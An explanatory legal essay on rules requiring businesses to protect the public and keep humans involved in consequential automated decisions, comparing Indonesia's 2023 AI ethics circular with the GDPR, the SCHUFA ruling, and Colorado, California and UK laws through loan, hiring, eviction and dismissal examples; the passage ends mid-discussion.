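# The duty of businesses to protect the public and not let AI decide alone

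## Where the principle comes from

Some laws and codes of conduct on artificial intelligence (AI) require businesses that use it to protect the public and not to let an AI system alone make decisions that seriously affect a person's life. For example, a woman applies for a loan on her phone. The lender's model scores her application below a cut-off, and she is refused within seconds, without anyone at the lender looking at her file. Under the principle, the lender has failed in its duty even if the score was accurate, because a person should have taken part in the decision.

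The Jakarta Post editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) counted automated decisions in consumer lending among the risks of AI in Indonesia because they could entrench social and economic bias. One of the plainest statements of the principle is an Indonesian ministerial circular of 2023, which puts the two duties next to each other. The idea goes back at least to a French statute of 1978.

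### The parties and the loop

The developer is the organisation that built the lender's model or put it on the market (the EU's AI Act calls it the provider). The deployer is the business or public body that uses the model in its own activity. Here that is the lender, which may also be the developer if its own engineers built the model. The decision to refuse the woman is a consequential decision, meaning one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Decisions on jobs, housing and medical care are also consequential. The refusal is also an automated decision, meaning one about a person that a computer system produces with no meaningful human involvement. A decision still counts as automated if an employee clicks through refusals without reading them.

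Engineers and lawyers describe the human's role by its position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and acts on it. With a human in the loop, no refusal goes out until a person has approved it. With a human on the loop (called "over the loop" in some instruments), the system sends refusals by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving or watching. Human oversight is the general term for any arrangement in which people supervise, correct or stop an AI system.

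In December 2023, Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK) published an AI ethics guide for financial technology firms, which would include the woman's lender. *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, described the guide's transparency principle as an assurance of "human in the loop". *Ethical Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Indonesia*, by another law firm, HBT, described the same principle as a "human-on-the-loop" approach. A lender that followed the first description would need enough staff to approve every refusal before it went out, while one that followed the second could manage with a few supervisors.

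### Indonesia's circular of 2023

Budi Arie Setiadi, then Indonesia's Minister of Communication and Informatics, signed Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023 on Artificial Intelligence Ethics on 19 December 2023. *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry* (Susanto, 2023) lists its three parts: ethical values, their implementation, and responsibility in the use and development of AI. The computing magazine InfoKomputer printed the list of responsibilities in Indonesian, and it begins with the two duties. In translation, the first is to protect the public in the operation of AI, especially in connection with the use of data. The second is to ensure that AI does not determine policy or make decisions that concern humanity. The other five include preventing racism and all acts that harm people, and attending to risk and crisis management.

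It is less clear whom the ministry was addressing. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners list three groups: businesses registered under the industrial class for AI-based programming, public operators of electronic systems, and private operators of electronic systems. HBT read the last two more narrowly, as operators that themselves engage in AI-based programming, and the minister's remarks at his press conference support that reading. On the narrow reading, the circular applies to a lender that wrote its own scoring model but may not apply to one that bought its model. That would be odd, since the lender using the model decides whether its output is final. The circular's definition of implementing AI gives slight support for covering both lenders, because it includes use as well as research, product development and marketing. The minister also meant the circular to cover foreign platforms that operate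 in Indonesia, according to Djawanews' *Resmi Kominfo Terbitkan Surat Edaran Etika Kecerdasan Buatan*.

The circular is not legally binding, as the minister told reporters when he presented it. He added that the development and use of AI remain subject to existing statutes such as the electronic information law and the data protection law. Nandini, a legislative drafter in the ministry's legal bureau, answered a student's questions in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*. She explained that a circular carries no sanctions and is outside Indonesia's hierarchy of laws. The ministry chose the form, she wrote, to fill a legal gap while slower legislation was on its way.

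The circular is nonetheless connected to enforceable rules in two ways. One is through business licensing. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a ministerial regulation in force since October 2025 requires AI-programming businesses to adopt internal policies on data and AI ethics and to report to the ministry every year. The circular gives guidance on what such a policy should contain. This helps with developers but does little about a lender that buys its model.

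The other route is Article 40A of the electronic information law, added by the law's second amendment, Law No. 1 of 2024. Parliament had already passed the amendment when the minister signed the circular, and it took effect two weeks after the signing, on 2 January 2024. The article makes the government responsible for a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem. For this purpose, the government can order operators of electronic systems to adjust those systems or take other specific action, and they must comply. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners report that a senior official indicated the ministry could use this power if it thought a business was ignoring the AI ethics requirements. The firm understands that the drafters kept the wording broad on purpose. If the ministry ordered the lender to put a person back into its loan decisions, the order would be binding under the statute, and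 the circular would be the ministry's reason for giving it.

### The word "sole"

Two law firms writing in English, Assegaf Hamzah & Partners and HBT, summarise the second duty as ensuring that AI is not the "sole determinant" of policies and decisions of the relevant kind. The Indonesian text has no equivalent of "sole". The clause in InfoKomputer reads *penentu kebijakan dan/atau pengambil keputusan yang menyangkut kemanusiaan*, a determiner of policy and/or taker of decisions that concern humanity. It uses neither *satu-satunya* nor *hanya*, the ordinary Indonesian words for "sole" and "only".

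InfoKomputer seems to have copied the circular rather than paraphrased it, since its text has misprints, such as "szbset" for "subset", that look like scanning errors. Susanto's English report of the minister's press conference doesn't include "sole" either, nor does the translation in Literasi Hukum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Its Impact on the Legal Profession*. An earlier draft would instead have required businesses to ensure that AI "does not replace human existence", according to a briefing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' notes. This is good evidence, but a business that must rely on the clause should still check it against the signed copy in the ministry's legal database.

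Suppose the lender now sends its refusals to an employee, who approves two hundred an hour without opening a file. If the clause includes the word "sole", the lender can argue in its defence that the model was not the sole decision-maker because the employee also decided. Without that word, the test is who determined the outcome, and here the model did. The Indonesian text omits "sole", so it is harder to satisfy by having an employee sign off on the model's decisions.

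The word makes no difference when a loan officer reads the file, weighs the score with everything else and makes up her own mind, because AI has not made the decision under either wording. The stricter text also does not rule out advice from AI, since the circular elsewhere describes AI programming as a support for human activity. Literasi Hukum interprets the clause this way for the courts, where AI may not replace a judge's decision but may give the judge a recommendation.

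The firms may have thought they were only making the drafters' meaning explicit, and it would be unwise to infer too much from one missing word in a guideline of this kind. Other summaries omit more. Tomofuji (2025), in *AI Laws and Guidelines Around the World*, shortens the clause to "restrictions on AI-based policy-making", which leaves out individual decisions such as the woman's. The translations also differ on what the decisions must concern. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners write "human livelihood", which easily covers a loan, whereas "humanity", the more literal translation of *kemanusiaan*, could suggest something more serious.

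Indonesia's legislature had used the word "only" (*hanya*) a year earlier, in Article 10 of the Personal Data Protection Law (Law No. 27 of 2022). The article gives people the right to object to decisions based only on automated processing that have legal consequences or significantly affect them. Such processing includes profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behaviour. The wording is close to Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

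Unlike the circular, Article 10 is binding law, but its wording is weaker. Under the circular, the lender should not let the model make the decision, whereas Article 10 lets the lender refuse the woman automatically and wait to see whether she objects. She can hardly object unless she knows, or guesses, that nobody looked at her application. Because Article 10 includes the word "only", the lender can also point to an employee who approves two hundred refusals an hour and argue that the right does not apply. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) reports that, as of January 2025, Indonesia had not yet set up its data protection authority and there had been no enforcement on automated decisions.

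### The presidential regulation that would follow

The government has been preparing a presidential regulation on AI ethics and another on a national AI roadmap. A draft dated 27 January 2026 sorts uses of AI into unacceptable, high and low risk, according to a briefing on Mondaq. The high-risk category covers AI that uses specific personal data, which includes personal financial data, and AI that may significantly affect areas such as employment, health, education or access to finance. The lender's model would be high risk for both reasons.

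Under the draft, businesses would assess their own systems, ministries would handle complaints and report on their sectors, and everyone would have two years to prepare. The draft contains no full licensing or sanctions regime. The briefing recommends human oversight for high-risk systems, bias testing and audit trails, but it cites no article that would forbid AI from deciding alone. JPNN's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres Peta Jalan dan Etika AI* reports that Irma Handayani, who leads the ministry's team on the roadmap regulation, described both texts in April 2026 as mainly guidelines to align government agencies.

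The government missed its mid-2025 target for issuing the regulation, then moved it to early 2026 and later to the end of the year, The Jakarta Post reported in November 2026. The newspaper's September editorial said the ministry's drafts were finished and waiting for President Prabowo Subianto's signature, but its November report said the government was still drafting. On 2 December, the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, still listed drafting a regulation on AI ethics among the steps he proposed for protecting the press, according to Okezone's *Wamenkomdigi Usulkan 4 Langkah Strategis Jaga Keberlanjutan Media di Era AI* (2026).

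The delay does not seem to come from doubt about the principle. At the ASEAN–Japan summit in Manila in November, the president stressed human control in the use of AI, as Putra (2026) reported in *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia*. Until he signs, the circular remains the country's interim framework.

### Earlier versions, from 1978 to 2021

The French data protection law of 6 January 1978 already distinguished between "the basis" and "the sole basis" of a decision. Legislators passed it after a public outcry over SAFARI, a plan to link government files on citizens through a single identification number. Article 2 limited the use of automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality in decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. The drafters chose the stricter wording for courts, which could not use such processing as the basis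 of a decision at all, while public authorities and private businesses could not use it as the *sole* basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results are invoked against them.

The EU adopted the milder version in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Member states had to give every person the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal or significant effects and was based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness, performance at work, reliability or conduct. A business could still automate a decision in connection with a contract if it granted the person's request or had suitable safeguards, such as letting the person give their point of view.

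In its amended proposal of 1992, the European Commission justified its rule by warning that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a machine's result, because it looks objective and beyond dispute, and so abdicate responsibility. That concern still holds, and it extends beyond the proposed rule because a person can formally make a decision while deferring to the machine.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies, extended the idea from data protection to AI in its 2019 AI principles. These call on everyone who develops or operates AI to put safeguards in place. The original text gave "capacity for human determination" as an example, which the 2024 revision replaced with "human agency and oversight". Neither version requires a human to make the decision in any particular case. The principles still had some influence in Jakarta, where, HBT note, OJK studied them before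 writing its guide for financial technology firms.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, is firmer. It accepts that people will sometimes choose to rely on AI because it works better, but says that the choice to cede control belongs to humans and that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability. It also says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Like the OECD's principles and Indonesia's circular, the recommendation is not binding.

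### Protection as the aim

The circular lists its two duties without connecting them. It is most sensible to treat protecting the public as the aim and having a human decide as one means to it. The first duty is much wider. It covers, for example, a lender leaking its applicants' data, which no loan officer could prevent by reading files more carefully. It therefore calls for other measures, such as security, testing for bias and a working complaints desk. Indonesia's trade ministry used measures of this kind when it regulated AI in electronic commerce in June 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, businesses must tell consumers where they have used AI and answer for the accuracy of what it generates, and platforms must give people a way to complain about AI output or have it corrected.

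A business can also fulfil one duty and fail in the other. A lender may have an officer review every refusal and still harm applicants, if the officer shares the model's bias or simply trusts the score. A bank's system that freezes a stolen card at three in the morning protects the customer because it acts without waiting for an employee. The freeze is still an automated decision, and a serious one for a customer stranded abroad with no other way to pay. She needs someone at the bank who answers the phone and has the power to lift the freeze.

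## Which outputs are decisions, and which decisions are covered

The lender in the opening example could argue that the duty doesn't apply because its model only produced a score and made no decision about the woman. It could also argue that the decision was too minor to be covered. The second argument would fail for a loan, but it is stronger when a bank freezes an account for a day or a shop charges one customer slightly more.

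### Scores, rankings, recommendations and decisions

A score is a number that estimates something about a person, such as her chance of missing a payment. A ranking places her among other people, so her position depends partly on who else applied. A recommendation proposes an action, such as rejecting her application. A decision settles what will happen to her.

These are easy to tell apart when a different person handles each one, but harder in the lender's system, where a rule refuses everyone who scores below 600 and the score and the refusal arrive in the same second. The lender's managers set that policy months before she applied and knew nothing about her, so it was the system that decided her case. The Indonesian circular mentions policy and decisions separately, so a lender could hardly satisfy it by keeping people in charge of the policy alone.

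### The SCHUFA judgment

The lender's argument becomes stronger if it buys its scores from another company, because then each company can say the other made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the private German credit agency involved. SCHUFA tells other businesses how creditworthy consumers are. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group has.

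A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

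Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects her "similarly significantly". The CJEU examined these conditions in that order.

1. The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble explains that a decision "may include a measure", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the word is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
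2. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question described the scoring as automated. The Court therefore held that the score rested solely on automated processing.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a poor score leads to refusal in almost all cases. A score with that result affects the person significantly, at the very least.

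The Court held that producing a score is itself the decision where a bank draws strongly on the score, so that it plays a "determining role" in granting credit. The bank's conduct is relevant only at the third step, as evidence of how much the score matters. On this reasoning, SCHUFA could not defend itself by pointing to a bank loan officer who signs the refusals, because the automated decision came before the file reached her.

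The judges were worried that dividing the work between two companies could leave a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, because SCHUFA had not refused anyone. OQ could not then demand from SCHUFA the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR guarantees to people subject to automated decisions. The bank might owe her that information but generally would not have it, so she could be left without an explanation for the refusal.

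The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies without a person having to invoke it, so it is much stronger than the right to object in Indonesia's Article 10. A business in SCHUFA's position needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about Germany's law on scoring, which regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU sent the case back for the Wiesbaden court to settle that point, as the law firm Michalsons noted.

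### What "draws strongly" leaves open

The phrase "almost all cases" described the Wiesbaden court's finding about German banks, and the CJEU did not turn it into a threshold. A bank that refuses seven in ten applicants with low scores may or may not draw strongly on the score. The finding also concerned only poor scores. If a bank uses the score to eliminate some applicants and then has its staff study the rest, the score determines the outcome for the first group but perhaps not for the second.

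The credit agency has a more awkward problem, because it may sell the same score to one bank that always follows it and another that barely looks at it. On the Court's reasoning, the agency has made a decision in the first case and supplied information in the second, though it did the same thing both times and may not know how either bank uses the score. The law firm Bristows observed in *Who is making the (automated) decisions* that the judgment extends Article 22 to service providers that only generate a score. Such a provider would be wise to ask its customers how they use its scores, and to put the answer in the contract.

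The CJEU built on SCHUFA in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The ruling addresses much of OQ's original complaint, but its outcome did not depend on how strongly a business must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision.

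### Colorado's test of influence

In the US state of Colorado, *Senate Bill 26-189* covers scores without treating them as decisions. It regulates technology whose output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The law applies if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

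Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026. It replaced the state's AI Act of 2024, which will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The deployer's main duties are to give notice, explain adverse outcomes, correct wrong data and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Enforcement may start later because xAI has challenged the law. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, if xAI files one.

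The test of influence is wider than the SCHUFA test, since an output can influence a decision without determining it. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) suggested four things to consider: whether the decision-maker looked at the output first, whether the decision matched it, whether she saw the primary evidence or only the output, and whether her judgement was independent. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), a score or ranking would be presumed influential if the result was consistent with it and either the decision-maker reviewed it or the business used it to screen what she saw, though the business could produce evidence to the contrary.

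The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that a person may reach the same result as the machine from separate evidence, and that correlation does not establish causation. This is a fair point, and it applies to SCHUFA too, because banks that refuse nearly all low scorers might have refused many of them anyway after reading their payslips. But only the business has the records that could show this, so it seems reasonable to presume that the output influenced the decision and let the business rebut that.

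AFSA (2026), a trade association of American consumer lenders, wanted fixed cut-offs for delinquency, bankruptcy and credit scores to count as evidence against influence. In its view, a machine that applies such a cut-off merely replicates a manual rule. This is persuasive for bankruptcy, because a clerk could get the same answer by checking a public register. It is much less persuasive for credit scores, because although people chose the cut-off, a model produced the score, and no clerk could work it out by hand.

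The statute has its own gap because it exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. Suppose an applicant explains in a letter that she missed two payments while in hospital, and the lender's software leaves this out of its summary. The omission could lead the lender to refuse her the loan, just as a low score could, even though the software neither scored her nor recommended anything.

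### Open standards and lists

A law that covers decisions, or outputs that influence them, has to separate serious decisions from trivial ones. The GDPR does this with an open standard, "legal or similarly significant effects". Legal effects are changes in a person's rights, such as the end of a tenancy. A decision has a similarly significant effect if it hurts a person about as much without changing her rights, such as the refusal of a loan she had no right to receive. Indonesia's standard, "concerning humanity", is also open, but much vaguer.

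An open standard can cover decisions that its drafters never imagined, but nobody knows exactly what it covers until a court rules. OQ complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later, in December 2023. Until there is a ruling, each business interprets the standard for itself and has an interest in finding that its decisions have no significant effects. The problem is worse in Indonesia, because a dispute over the meaning of a non-binding circular may never reach a court.

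California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, apply to a list of "significant decisions". These are decisions that result in the provision or denial of financial or lending services, housing, education, health care, or work and pay (Faegre Drinker, *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). Colorado's list has the same five areas and adds insurance and essential government services (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

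A business can check a list fairly quickly to see whether a decision is covered, but the list may omit decisions that matter. The Austrian customer's phone contract would probably fall outside both American lists, though a person without a phone may struggle to find work or speak to a doctor. Small differences in wording also affect which decisions are covered. California's list includes opportunities for independent contractors, whereas Colorado's covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. A delivery company that drops a self-employed driver because of an algorithm's rating could be covered in California but not in Colorado.

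Lists can also cover too much, since many decisions about work or housing are trivial. California's rules cover employee scheduling, according to National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*. Moving a shift from Tuesday to Wednesday rarely matters much, but cutting someone's week from thirty hours to twelve does. Colorado's legislators exempted routine scheduling as long as it does not materially influence things like pay.

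A list of decisions and an open standard can work together. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules*, which implement a separate law, attach the phrase "legal or other similarly significant effects" to a list that includes criminal justice and "essential goods or services". The last item could well include a phone contract. It would be better still to treat the list as a minimum and apply the open standard to everything else. A business would then know the obvious cases in advance and could not ignore a serious one because nobody had listed it.

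### The application nobody opens

An employer receives 400 applications for one job. Software ranks them, and the hiring manager reads from the top until she has enough good candidates. She stops at number 40, and the applicant at number 310 hears nothing.

The manager chose among only forty people, so applicant 310 was ruled out by her place in the ranking and the point at which the manager stopped reading. This is true even if the employer says that the software rejected nobody and that the manager chose whom to hire. If only 35 people had applied, the manager would have read every application, and even the last place in the ranking would not have ruled anyone out. A ranking can therefore become a decision because more people apply, without any change in the software.

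Under the GDPR, the SCHUFA reasoning fits her case well, because a low rank almost always leads to rejection and the preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of a decision. Colorado's rules, which the state adopted in November, cover her too. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes almost the same situation and warns that the ranking may have materially influenced the outcome even though a person made the final choice. Hiring a recruitment firm to run the software would not help the employer. Under the October draft of the rules, an employer that hires from a staffing company's AI shortlist remains responsible for compliance, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

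The outcome in California is less certain. The state's regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* explains that a reviewer has to consider the output along with other relevant information. The manager did that for forty applicants but considered nothing for the other 360, and it would be odd if her review of the forty excused the employer for the rest.

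### The account frozen for a day

A bank's system flags a payment as likely fraud and freezes the customer's account until the next morning. The flag is a classification, and the freeze is a decision, like the freeze on the stolen card. Whether the decision is serious depends on the customer and the timing. A customer with a second account may never notice, but one who has to pay a deposit on a flat by five o'clock may lose the flat.

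An open standard can take account of this only afterwards, because the bank's system has no information about the flat when it freezes the account. The bank has to judge by how such freezes tend to affect its customers. If a fair number of customers lose something important, the bank should treat the whole class of freezes as serious.

Under the GDPR's preamble, a law may authorise automated decisions to monitor fraud, provided that people can still obtain human intervention and challenge the result. Colorado's statute goes further by excluding activities relating to fraud prevention from its definition of a consequential decision. Because this exemption depends on the purpose of the technology, it doesn't limit how long a bank may freeze an account, even though the case for letting the bank act first weakens as the freeze continues. A customer locked out for three months over a mistaken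 flag would seem to have no more protection under this law than one locked out overnight.

### The personalised price

When software sets a price for each customer, its output is often the decision itself, because the customer is offered the price the model produces. It is harder to tell whether the duty covers that decision, since the customer can still buy.

California's wording, "provision or denial", does not fit pricing decisions well. A lender that offers one applicant a loan at 9% and another at 30% has provided both loans, even if the second applicant cannot afford hers. Colorado's definition explicitly includes a decision on a differentiated price if it is reasonably likely to "materially limit, delay, effectively deny" or fundamentally alter a person's access to something on the list. Doubling one driver's insurance premium could qualify, but doubling an air fare would not, because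 flights are not on the list. Under the GDPR, whether either decision is covered would depend on how seriously the price affected the person.

Even a person with a right to complain may have trouble using it, because Colorado measures a worse price against the terms offered to "similarly situated consumers", and a customer sees only her own quotation. Both drafting methods also miss harm that is small for each person but large in total, because they examine one person's decision at a time. If a retailer charges two million people three euros more each because a model predicts that they will not shop around, it takes six million euros without seriously affecting any one of them. A business that takes the duty to protect the public seriously would also have to look at the total.

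### Small steps to an eviction notice

A tenant's rent arrives two days late because of a bank holiday. The landlord's software adds a fee. When she pays the next month's rent, the software puts part of the money towards the fee, so her rent is short. It adds another fee and labels her high risk, which removes the option of a payment plan from her online account. After the third shortfall, the software generates an eviction notice and emails it to her.

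SCHUFA gives the tenant some protection. The CJEU treated a score as a decision in itself when it determined what followed, so a high-risk label that leads to an eviction notice in almost all cases is also a decision. But each fee may make eviction only slightly more likely, and if no earlier step determines the outcome, the test covers only the notice. The notice is a decision with serious effects under any sensible reading of the GDPR, and a decision about someone's home is hard to exclude from those "concerning humanity".

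Colorado's list includes residential leases, and the statute counts a decision that terminates access to a service or opportunity as an adverse outcome. The landlord might still reply that charging the fees was a routine business process and that emailing the notice was only "communication of decisions", which the statute gives as an example of a routine process. That reply should fail because the exemption does not cover processes that materially influence a person's access to housing. And if the email only communicated a decision, the landlord should be able to say who made it.

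A homeowner who falls behind on a mortgage is in a somewhat better position. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the November rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection in financial or lending services, and advises companies to review how they use AI to manage late payments and repayment arrangements. Small errors can still be corrected easily at those stages.

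The landlord would do best to start from the notice and work backwards through every automated step it depended on, treating them all as one decision. Testing each tool separately would miss the problem, because each did what its designers intended. An employee asked to approve the notice without the payment history would miss it too, because she would see three months of unpaid rent, no obvious mistake, and nothing that pointed to the bank holiday.

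## When AI counts as the sole decision-maker

Suppose the landlord's employee glances at the eviction notice and approves it. The landlord can now claim that a person made the decision. This may or may not take the eviction outside the rules, because laws differ a good deal in how large a part AI must play in a decision before they apply.

A dismissal shows the differences. Software in a warehouse scores each worker's productivity by the number of parcels they pack per hour. Every Friday it recommends dismissing anyone who has scored below a cut-off for three weeks running. One worker's score has fallen because the scanner at her bench keeps failing. Her manager sees her name, her score and a button marked "approve". He clicks it, and she loses her job that afternoon.

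### "Solely"

The hardest test to meet applies to British intelligence services, which have their own rules on "entirely automated" decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it. The warehouse manager had such an opportunity, so the dismissal would not count as entirely automated under this test. That would be true even if he had gone on holiday and the system had sent out the dismissal after waiting a day for his objection.

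The GDPR's test is more familiar but less clear. Article 22(1), as reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, protects people against serious decisions "based solely on automated processing". A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract, so the dispute is over "solely". In ordinary English, a decision that needs a manager's approval is not based solely on automated processing, and the employer would argue this first.

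The worker has two replies. The first is that a person's involvement counts only if they do something of substance. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's local authorities, similarly says that human review must be more than a token gesture. The second reply, based on SCHUFA, is that if managers approve nearly every dismissal the software proposes, the score itself may be the decision, made before any manager clicks to approve it.

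If Article 22(1) applies, the employer needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2): contractual necessity, authorisation by law or explicit consent. None fits the warehouse well. The employer may well need a way to dismiss people who don't do the work, but not necessarily one that excludes a manager's judgement, especially when it already employs a manager. A law authorising automated dismissals would be unusual. Consent is also a weak basis, because a worker who fears for her job can hardly refuse.

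The GDPR therefore gives the worker strong protection if the decision about her counts as "solely" automated, and perhaps none under Article 22 if it doesn't.

### "No meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A keeps the word "solely" but defines it to mean that there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

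This defeats the argument that any human involvement is enough. The manager looked at a name and a number and didn't know the scanner was broken, so it would be hard to call his involvement meaningful. The words "in the taking of the decision" also help the worker, because the engineer who chose the cut-off wasn't involved in taking the decision about her, and neither was the personnel officer who might hear her complaint next month.

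Under Article 22A, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. A productivity score is profiling, since it evaluates a person's performance at work. Parliament didn't specify how profiling should affect the judgment, but presumably the more a decision relies on a profile, the more a person must do for their involvement to count as meaningful.

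The definition protects workers better than the EU's bare "solely", but the rules for decisions that meet it are now weaker. The old Article 22 prohibited solely automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applied. The new articles generally allow them if the employer has safeguards in place. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework, and notes that it doesn't apply retroactively. A worker whose employer dismissed her this way in January 2026 could still rely on the old rule. One dismissed in March can expect the employer to tell her about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she wants it and allow her to contest the result, but she is out of work in the meantime.

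The prohibition still applies to decisions that use special categories of data, such as health data. Suppose the warehouse's software also records sick leave and the reasons for it, and lowers the scores of people who take a lot. Article 22B would then forbid a solely automated dismissal unless the packer had explicitly consented to the employer using all the data behind the decision, or a contract or law provided a ground and there was also a substantial public interest. An employer would struggle to show a substantial public interest in dismissing a packer over sick leave.

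"Meaningful" is a vague word. Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, saying which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. This could settle hard cases much faster than the courts would. It would also let a minister declare that a person's quick sign-off is enough.

### "Replace or substantially replace"

California's privacy regulations define the technology rather than the decision. They apply to computing tools that handle personal information in order to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as the state's privacy agency repeated when it answered its critics in CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*. The regulations leave "replace" undefined, according to JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*. To "substantially replace" human decision-making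 is to use the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, which in turn has a definition with three parts. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

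All three parts are necessary. The warehouse manager has the authority if his employer really lets him refuse. He may know how the score works, but if he believes a low score always means slow packing, he doesn't know how to interpret it. He clearly fails the second part because he looked only at the score. The technology has therefore substantially replaced human decision-making, and the employer must comply with the regulations, including their rules on notice, from 1 January 2027.

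Software that the regulations cover in one warehouse could be exempt in another, where a manager checks the equipment log and talks to the shift supervisor before deciding. A vendor therefore can't promise a customer that its product is exempt, because exemption depends on what the customer's managers routinely do.

The agency had considered a wider rule. An earlier draft, recorded in AGORA as *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decisions. Under that wording, the careful manager's use of the score might well have been covered too, because the score drew his attention to the worker. The draft also gave a similar example, in which a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss is using automated decision-making technology. A second draft, which the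 privacy company Syrenis printed, narrowed "facilitate" to "replace" but still included technology used to "execute a decision". The final definition dropped that phrase.

National Law Review described a "human involvement" exception, under which a company avoids the compliance work if it trains its reviewers and they actively analyse the output and other relevant information. This is reasonable when the review is real. But if the worker's manager studies her case properly and still dismisses her, these regulations no longer entitle her to anything, even though the score started the process.

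### "Solely" and "primarily" in California's employment law

California's SB 947 addresses the same problem from the employer's side and covers disciplinary and termination decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets two thresholds.

An employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system for such a decision. If it "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision, either with the data behind the output or with other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. The employer may not use the output for the decision if it can't corroborate the output or if the reviewer concludes that the output is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". Neither duty applies if the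 employer doesn't rely primarily on the output.

The warehouse worker's employer acted unlawfully whether or not the manager's click counts as human involvement. If it doesn't, the employer relied solely on the score. Even if it does, the employer relied primarily on it, because the manager had no other information and nobody corroborated the score. The employer's only good defence would be that the score was a minor factor, and nothing on the manager's screen supports that.

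The case is harder if the manager does a little more. Suppose he opens the packing data, sees that she packed 61 parcels an hour against a target of 90, and confirms that the score was right. He has used "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system), which the law allows. But he has only checked the calculation, and he couldn't tell from the count that it was low because the scanner kept failing.

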